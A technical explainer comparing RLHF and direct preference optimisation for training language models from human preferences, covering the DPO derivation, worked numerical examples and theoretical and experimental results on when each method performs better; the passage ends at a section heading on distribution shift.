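# When RLHF outperforms direct preference optimisation: several objectives, large preference datasets and feedback from deployed users

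## How RLHF and DPO train a model from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, using a loss much like an ordinary classifier's, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Some writers count DPO as a kind of RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use RLHF to mean only the two-stage method, and any comparison with DPO needs this narrower definition.

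RLHF and DPO usually come after two earlier stages of training. A base model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers then teaches it to respond to requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides current practice into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer or a piece of code is right. So a lot of the reinforcement learning now used to train language models isn't RLHF, even when it uses the same algorithm.

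The *policy*, π, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Developers collect comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that annotators in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings on synthetic tasks. Developers can also get many pairs from one ranking. For *Training language models to follow instructions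 with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote and judged data, ranking four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and a method that learns from them needs some model of the noise.

Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

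$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that the higher-scoring one wins. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, while a lead of 1 gives the better response 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data identify rewards only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The labels therefore show which answer is better, but not whether both are good or both are poor. DPO depends on the fact that such a shift doesn't affect the probabilities.

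Fitting the scores is logistic regression on reward differences. Write y_w for the preferred response in a pair and y_l for the other, and let r_φ be a neural network with adjustable weights φ. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset. A pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 1 contributes a loss of 0.31; the same margin in the wrong direction costs 1.31.

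The reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of a score for each token in its vocabulary. The InstructGPT team took a supervised fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that produces the token scores, and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and response together. In the standard design Lambert describes, a linear layer reads the model's internal state at the last token, once the model has processed the whole response. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each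 other only slightly more often, so there wasn't much room for a better score.

### The objective, and how PPO and GRPO optimise it

With a reward model in hand, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy puts probability on responses the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward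 model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the annotators judged only style.

The average reward is hard to maximise directly because it is taken over responses that the policy itself generates. These responses consist of discrete tokens, so a developer can't simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

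Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that the early RLHF systems used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. Each round begins with a batch of samples from the current policy. For every token, the algorithm estimates an *advantage*, meaning how much better things turned out than expected, where the expectation comes from a second network, the value function, that trains alongside the policy. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and after the first pass the policy no longer matches the one that produced the samples. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio ρ between each token's new and old probability and maximises

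$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a token's probability has moved by more than about 20% in the favoured direction, there is nothing to gain from moving it further on that batch.

This clipping is different from the KL penalty, though both restrain the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that clipping limits change relative to the policy from the latest round, which is updated during training, while the KL penalty is relative to a frozen reference model. Clipping affects how fast the policy changes, while the KL penalty affects which policy is best. In PPO-based RLHF, the penalty β log(π/π_ref) is subtracted from the reward at each token. This setup requires four models in memory at once: the policy, reference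 model, reward model and value function.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs) and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Clipping works as in PPO, but the KL penalty is added to the loss instead of being included in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04 in those runs. Some recent work on mathematical reasoning drops the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it while also using a rule-based checker as the source of reward. DPO and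 RLHF are two solutions to the same problem only when that problem includes the KL penalty, so the equivalence does not apply to this kind of training.

### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that the KL-penalised objective has an exact mathematical solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The derivation takes four steps.

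**The optimal policy.** Fix a prompt. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over the policy's responses (flip the sign and divide by β). The reward term fits inside the logarithm, which turns the expression into the average of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own total,

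$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

fixes that and leaves a KL divergence between π and a proper distribution, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

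The optimal model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula can't be used directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, so RLHF approximates the optimum by sampling.

**The reward as a log ratio.** Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

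So any reward function can be written in terms of its optimal policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

**The normaliser cancels.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

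**The loss.** What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains a policy and no reward model. Put a trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, and fit it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

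This is the reward model's loss from before, with the score r_φ replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is called the *implicit reward*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still involves reward modelling, since the policy's log ratio now serves as the reward model. The original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", makes the same point.

Each gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log probability of the preferred response, y_w, and lowers that of the other, y_l, with a weight of β times σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is initially zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2. As the policy learns to rank a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair's weight shrinks towards zero, and the pairs it still gets wrong have the most influence on the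 update. Training doesn't require generating any text, because the loss uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two existing responses in each pair.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the β in the DPO loss equals the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the noise in the annotators' choices. β is often described as the strength of the KL penalty, which is correct only when the noise scale is set to 1, as in the usual derivation. This convention is harmless in the derivation, but the same β corresponds to different KL coefficients for datasets with different noise scales.

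### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model produces equally often. A has a true reward of 1, B has a true reward of 0, and β = 0.5.

Under RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies A's probability by exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 and B's by exp(0) = 1, then normalises so that the two sum to 1. Both started at one half, so A's probability becomes 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88.

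DPO trains on the preference labels without using the rewards. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose A in 73% of comparisons, because σ(1) = 0.73. With enough labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted preference matches that frequency, which requires the implicit reward of A to exceed that of B by 1. Since β is 0.5, the log ratios must differ by 2, so A is e² = 7.39 times as likely as B and again has a probability of 0.88.

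The implicit reward for A is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5), about 0.28, and for B it is 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5), about −0.72. Both are below the true rewards by β log Z(x), the term that cancelled, which is about 0.72 here. Because the shift is the same for both, the difference between them is still 1.

The trained policy gives A more often (88%) than annotators choose it (73%). The two figures are equal only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the optimal policy would give A more than 99.99% of the time.

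The example also relies on the equal starting probabilities. In general, as an identity in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, makes plain, the optimal policy's log odds for A over B are the reference model's log odds plus the reward difference over β. Had the reference model produced A only 10% of the time, the log odds would go from −2.2 to −0.2, and A would finish at about 45%, still behind a response that annotators like less. This is the correct answer to the KL-penalised problem, which trades reward against staying close to the reference model. (Yang and colleagues go on to argue that the equivalence of the two methods is itself conditional on the reference model.)

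### When both methods reach the same policy

The agreement in the example holds more generally under several assumptions. Human preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods must use the same reference model and the same β, β must be above zero, and the reference model must give every response a nonzero probability. Rafailov and colleagues proved that under the last two conditions the log-ratio form can represent every reward function, up to a prompt-dependent shift that doesn't affect preferences. DPO therefore loses no generality in principle by writing rewards this way.

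That theorem assumes that the policy can take any form, but real policies and reward models are networks of limited size. For these, Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO both attain the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective if the reward model can represent the true reward function and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. The proof also assumes exact optimisation, with unlimited preference data and no error in minimising each loss. Even under these conditions, the two methods may take different paths to the optimum and converge at different speeds. No actual training run meets all the conditions, so one method may outperform the other in practice.

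### Offline, online and on-policy training

The two methods also differ in where their training responses come from, though the usual terms for this are imprecise. Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed set of responses, and *online* when it keeps generating and scoring new ones. *On-policy* data are responses from the current version of the policy. Wang and colleagues further distinguish between responses from a fixed dataset, from another model, and from the policy itself, either as it is now or as it was a few steps ago. In practice, PPO trains on responses from a policy a few steps old, because it reuses each batch several times.

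Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses. In the original recipe, the reference model writes these responses, so they resemble the policy's own output at the start of training but less so as the policy changes. Many developers instead reuse public datasets of responses from other models. RLHF is online in its second stage, when the policy writes new responses to prompts and the reward model scores them. No human needs to review these responses. For example, the InstructGPT team's reinforcement learning dataset had 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

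An RLHF system can sample constantly from its current policy while relying on human judgements of an older policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues called a setup "online" if annotators kept judging samples from the improving policy and developers periodically retrained the reward model, and "offline" if all the labels concerned the original model. Both setups are online by the definitions above, because the policy generates its own training responses in each. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

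Online DPO trains on new responses from the current policy rather than on a fixed dataset. The policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a reward model, a person or another language model picks the better one. The DPO loss updates the policy on that pair, and the cycle repeats. When this happens in a few large rounds, researchers usually call it iterative DPO. Wang and colleagues classify online DPO as on-policy, like RLHF, and plain DPO as offline. In Shi and colleagues' formal version, the sampling distribution may depend on the current policy, but the gradient is computed as if the sampled pairs were fixed data. Online DPO therefore samples on-policy, as RLHF does, but does not use a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO or GRPO.

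### Three conditions and three ingredients

*DeepSeekMath* describes every training method of this family by its data source, its reward function and its algorithm. A similar split shows how much the phrase "RLHF beats DPO" runs together, since standard RLHF differs from standard DPO in three ways at once:

| Method | Separate reward model | On-policy sampling | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
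|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO with a rule-based checker | no | yes | yes |
| Online DPO, reward model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Online DPO, human judge | no | yes | no |
| DPO on pairs that a reward model labelled | yes | no | no |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | no | no | no |

Those who favour RLHF over DPO usually cite a condition under which its extra steps should help. A developer may want to balance several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and set their relative weight after collecting the data. The preference dataset may be very large. Or the valuable signal may appear only after release, in users' ratings and reactions. In each case, any advantage could come from the separate reward model, the on-policy sampling or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the practical advice depends on which. If it comes from sampling,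 online DPO should capture most of it. If it comes from the reward model, a developer could use one to label pairs and still train offline. The advantage is evidence for the reinforcement learning algorithm itself only if RLHF still outperforms online DPO when online DPO uses the same reward model to label its pairs.

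## Why learning a reward first can beat learning the policy directly

RLHF often does better than DPO on the same preference data, even though a reward model fitted to a set of preference pairs can't hold more information about those people's preferences than the pairs do, and may well hold less. The responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning add no information about those preferences either, because the reward model that scores them learned about preferences only from the original pairs. Processing data can't increase the information they carry about their source, a result known as the data-processing inequality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain why learning a reward model first helps anyway.

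### When the detour changes nothing

They first proved that learning a reward first makes no difference under ideal conditions. Every policy defines a reward function, called its implicit reward, and the main condition is that the reward model can represent exactly the set of these implicit rewards. Fitting the reward model and training with DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they arrive at the same function. The second stage of RLHF finds the optimal policy for this reward, which is the policy that DPO reached in a single step.

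The proof assumes exact optimisation. When there is a reference model, it also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy overall. Unlike Shi and colleagues' equivalence proof, it doesn't assume unlimited data, so the two methods should still agree on a small or lopsided dataset, including in their mistakes.

Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so by default they come close to meeting the main condition. One might therefore expect RLHF and DPO to perform about equally well in practice.

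### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues checked this on a standard task, summarising forum posts, with about 93,000 human preference pairs and open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss in both the offline and online arms to rule out the possibility that PPO is simply a better optimiser. The offline arm ran DPO on the human pairs. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. Both arms took the same number of gradient steps with the same settings. The policy wrote all its summaries at the start, so the online arm was a single round of iterative DPO.

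The online arm clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a later run that varied the amount of data, it led by 10 to 12 points in win rate. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and the result beat a second pass of offline DPO over the human pairs. None of this used new human judgements, so the reward model had evidently learned something from the existing pairs that offline DPO had not.

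GPT-4o might have been biased towards the outputs of online training, so the team also computed a score that doesn't involve GPT-4o. This score combines how well the policy accounts for the human preference data with how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The extra online round improved that score too.

This is not evidence for PPO or GRPO, since neither was tested. The gap has to come from the separate reward model, from sampling the current policy, or from both.

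### Explanations that fell short

Responses from the current policy may be more useful to train on. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified a mechanism for this, given that the labels on those responses come from a model trained on the old data. They add that, with a reward model, one could in theory compute the optimal policy without sampling. This second point matters little in practice because nobody can enumerate every possible summary, so training relies on sampling to find summaries with high reward.

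A related explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model when the preference pairs cover too few of the responses the policy might give. This probably contributes, but both arms of the experiment used the same form of regularisation, and in earlier work adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't close the whole gap.

Redundant examples might also make it easier to find a good policy, much as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. To test this, the team generated and scored summaries for more posts, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

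Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human preference pairs compared summaries from many sources, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs generated by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, which counts against this explanation. However, online DPO starting from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO. The team had expected this, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. I think the result still helps to show where the advantage comes from. When the offline pairs came from the starting policy, the reward model gave no advantage until training had changed the summaries that the policy generated.

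The last candidate explanation was that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The team trained three scorers from the same starting network. These were an ordinary reward model, a scorer that adds up token log probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also uses the reference model. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability scorer and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each scorer had to pick the best of many newly written summaries. So the ordinary reward model does generalise better, but it is also ahead on data like its training data, and that lead is still unexplained.

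### Judging summaries and writing them

Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a reward first can help because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Computer scientists call this a generation–verification gap. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving it. A reward model only has to identify a good summary once it is finished, while a policy has to choose, at every token, a continuation that leads to one.

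This doesn't yet explain the result, because the two networks are the same size and could represent equally complicated functions. The explanation also assumes that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first, and need fewer examples to do so. If that is right, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule that fits the pairs, and reinforcement learning (or online DPO) trains the policy to write summaries that satisfy it. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage loses nothing, RLHF gives the same answer as fitting the preference data directly over that smaller set of policies. DPO would do as well if it were restricted to the same set, but they know of no convenient way to do that except by learning a reward first.

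They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and that larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much model capacity.

Stronger evidence comes from two tasks designed to remove the gap. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, so the policy had hardly any planning to learn. The online round improved on offline DPO by only about 1 point of win rate. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a metric based on how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knew them could write them out. The online round brought no improvement on this task. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

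Most rival explanations don't predict these two results, but each task changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave the policy little to discover by sampling. A reward model is unlikely to predict overlap with a reference summary it can't see, so its labels may just have been poor. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

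### What DPO has to learn at each token

Shi and colleagues give a more exact account of why the policy is the harder thing to learn. The earlier formula for the optimal policy covers whole responses, but a language model produces one token at a time. Written for a single token, the formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,q(x,\,y_{\le t})/\beta}$$

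where y_{<t} stands for the tokens so far and q is the value of adding the token y_t. If that token ends the response, q is simply the reward. Otherwise it depends on everything that could follow:

$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q(x,\,y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta}\Big]$$

with s the next token, drawn from the reference model. The value of an early token therefore mixes the reward with the reference model's habits.

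Suppose a response has two tokens, an opening and an ending, and β = 0.5. A good ending earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0, whatever the opening. The reference model produces a good ending half the time after opening X and one time in ten after opening Y. The formula gives X a value of 0.72 and Y a value of 0.25, so the optimal policy's odds of choosing X over Y are about 2.6 times the reference model's. A reward model only has to learn that good endings earn 1, whereas a DPO-trained policy also has to learn the values of the openings. Those values would change if the reference model got better at producing good endings after Y, even if the reward stayed the same.

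In RLHF, the reinforcement learning stage works out these token values by trial and error. DPO has no such stage, so the policy has to learn them from the preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues make the same point by noting that an exponential and a normalisation are enough to turn token values into a policy, but turning a reward into either one requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

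### How much data each method needs

A harder target should take more data to learn. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which the response has two tokens and the reward is a weighted sum of d features, only k of which affect the first token's part of the reward. People may well judge many things on a few criteria, and Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough for an effective reward model.

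A reward learner can exploit this sparsity by looking for the few features that matter. DPO can't, because the value of the first token depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which generally involves all d features. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the estimated reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for the best reward learner and d/n for DPO. The table gives these errors for d = 1,000 and k = 50, ignoring constants.

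| Method | Order of the error | 10,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, at most k features allowed | k log d / n | 0.035 | 0.00035 |
| Reward learning, penalty on total feature weight | √(k log d / n) | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The method in the first row beats DPO by a factor of about three, but it has to find the best set of 50 features out of 1,000, which is impractical to do exactly. The second row is the version that a computer can run efficiently, and its guarantee is worse than DPO's in both columns. Both rows give upper limits on the error of reward learning, so the real error could be lower. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², or around a million pairs here. At 10,000 pairs, DPO is guaranteed to achieve an error of 0.1 but could do better.

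Ordinary reward models use neither of these sparse methods. The theorem can explain their success only if gradient descent favours sparse or simple rewards by itself, which Swamy and colleagues also assume. The theorem shows that DPO can destroy a useful structure in the reward, but not how much data a real reward model saves.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) reached a less one-sided result in an earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assumed that rewards are linear in one set of features and that the policy's log probabilities are linear in another, up to normalisation. Apart from a term from the KL penalty, the loss in true reward compared with the best policy is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features.

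RLHF does better on small datasets and DPO on large ones, because DPO's loss falls faster as the number of preference pairs, n, grows. If the reward and the policy each have d features, the two methods perform equally at n = d/β², or 100,000 pairs for d = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues note that large language models usually have fewer preference pairs than features, which would put them in the range where RLHF does better. They also show that tuning β to the size of the dataset can reduce DPO's loss to order √(d_P/n). The difference between the methods then depends on whether the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

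On these analyses, DPO should catch up with RLHF when the preference dataset is very large. Swamy and colleagues expect the same in the limit, because enough preference pairs would determine the right policy without a judge. If large datasets do favour RLHF, as is commonly claimed, there must be another reason.

Experiments on data size only partly agree. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies from GPT-2-Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As the data shrank, the reward model pulled ahead of DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their data, but found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. However, Shi and colleagues compared how well each model had learned the reward,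 while Swamy and colleagues compared the summaries that the finished policies wrote. Neither test reached a dataset large enough for DPO to catch up, and Swamy and colleagues suspect that summarisation would need far more pairs than they had.

### When a network is too small for its target

More data doesn't help if the network can't represent what it is supposed to learn. Shi and colleagues analysed this case, assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. They scored each policy by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

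| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy adequate** | Tie | DPO wins or ties |
| **Policy too weak** | RLHF wins or ties | Either can win; online DPO can beat both |

A small example from their proofs shows how a weak policy hurts DPO. There are three possible responses, which the reference model gives equally often. A and B each have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The policy network can only represent policies where C's log probability is halfway between those of A and B, and where those two are at most 4 apart. The ideal policy would almost never give C and would split its answers between A and B, but this network can't do that.

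Annotators choose A over B half the time, which pushes DPO towards keeping the two equally likely, and C then stays equally likely too. Favouring A would improve the fit to comparisons of A with C, but it would worsen the fit to comparisons of B with C by more. The policy therefore ends up identical to the reference model and gives C, the bad answer, a third of the time, for a value of 8. RLHF maximises expected reward and doesn't have to match the annotators' choices, so it can give up B, a good answer, to make C less likely. It gives A about 87% of the time and C about 12%, for a value of about 9.9.

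Online DPO doesn't fix this. Shi and colleagues tried online DPO with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective closely, and it also ended at the reference model. RLHF's advantage in this case comes from maximising expected reward instead of fitting preference probabilities, so DPO wouldn't gain it from better sampling or a better judge.

The result reverses when the reward model is limited instead of the policy. The reward model can't score C below both A and B, so it gives all three the same score, and RLHF stays at the reference model. DPO's policy is unrestricted, so it reaches the ideal policy, which has a value of about 11.6. Nika and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their linear setting. If the reward model can't express the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data can't remove, whereas DPO can shrink its error by lowering β as the dataset grows.

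When both networks have the same limitation, RLHF and offline DPO tie again, and online DPO can beat them. For example, if the rewards are 24, 12 and 0 and both networks have the same halfway restriction, RLHF and offline DPO give A about 59% of the time. Online DPO gives it 87% of the time, which raises the value from about 15.6 to about 20.3. A limited network cannot fit every comparison well, and on-policy sampling gives more weight to comparisons between responses the network actually produces. RLHF doesn't get this benefit here because its reward model was trained only on the reference model's responses. Collecting new human labels during training might help RLHF in the same way.

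When the reward model and the policy are limited to different degrees, either RLHF or direct preference optimisation can perform better. Even a more flexible reward model can make RLHF worse if the policy can't make good use of what the reward model has learned.

Shi and colleagues checked the four cases with GPT-2-Large. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward, so they could give RLHF a perfect reward model when needed. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. They compared RLHF with online rather than offline DPO and ran each experiment three times.

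RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and a weak policy. Online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. It also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. When both were adequate, the result depended on the scale of the reward, and RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest scale tested. Online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective well only when the errors in its implicit reward are small.

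These results fit the theory, but the set-up guaranteed that a network could represent the true reward exactly, which nobody can guarantee for real human preferences. The three-response examples prove that each outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. For a current model with many billions of parameters, limited data is probably a more common problem than a network that is too small, and Shi and colleagues treat a shortage of data as a kind of hidden weakness in the model. The theory also assumes that online DPO receives accurate preference labels. If a weak reward model supplies them instead, online DPO inherits the same errors as RLHF.

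### When the reference model favours the wrong answer

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the reference model. They argue that DPO implicitly assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response in every training pair a higher probability than the other one. The assumption fails when the reference model's log odds for the preferred response are at or below −Δr/β, where Δr is the difference in true reward between the two responses.

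In such cases, a policy can reduce the DPO loss and still favour the worse response, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model. A policy that moves the log odds of the better response from −5 to −3 has improved, but it still gives the worse response 20 times as often. Progress also slows as the policy improves, because the pair gets less weight in training. If the log odds start at −47 and β = 0.1, that weight has fallen to about 2% of its initial value by the time the two responses are equally likely.

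Yang and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the assumption holds. They accept in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO works with or without it, and Shi and colleagues prove the equivalence without it, given unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where the reference model gave A only 10% of the time, yet both methods would raise that to about 45%.

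If each pair has a single label, DPO keeps pushing the preferred response upwards, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The argument for a difference between the methods is that RLHF instead stops at a finite optimum. But a reward model fitted to a single label per pair has the same problem as DPO, and DPO has it with good reference models as well as bad ones. The assumption does identify when the optimum shared by the two methods ranks a pair the wrong way round.

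They measured this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, and the assumption failed for 45.5% of the preference pairs in a common dataset. That figure depends on the scale of the reward. The average Δr/β was 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would then choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores probably aren't on the Bradley–Terry scale. Even a reward difference of 1 would add only 10 to the log odds, while the reference model's log odds had a standard deviation of about 47, so many pairs would still fail. Some of that spread may reflect length, since a longer response usually has a much lower total probability whatever its quality.

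The team also deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data before preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. The team's own variant, which requires a larger improvement on each pair than DPO does, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

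These experiments didn't include training an RLHF policy, so they show that DPO performs badly with a poor reference model, but not that RLHF would perform better. With the same reference model and KL penalty, RLHF's optimum would rank many of the same pairs incorrectly. A better reference model or a smaller β would move the optimum towards the correct rankings for both methods.

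## Why sampling from the current model matters

As a policy changes, its output drifts from the stored responses that offline DPO trains on, a mismatch called distribution shift. For a stored pair, the DPO loss depends only on how likely the policy is to give those two responses, so the policy can start giving a new kind of answer without changing the loss. In RLHF, a new kind of answer appears in the next batch of samples, where it receives a reward model score and a KL penalty. Fresh samples add no information about human preferences, as Swamy and colleagues correctly point out, but unlike stored pairs, they show what the policy now writes.

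### A response missing from the data

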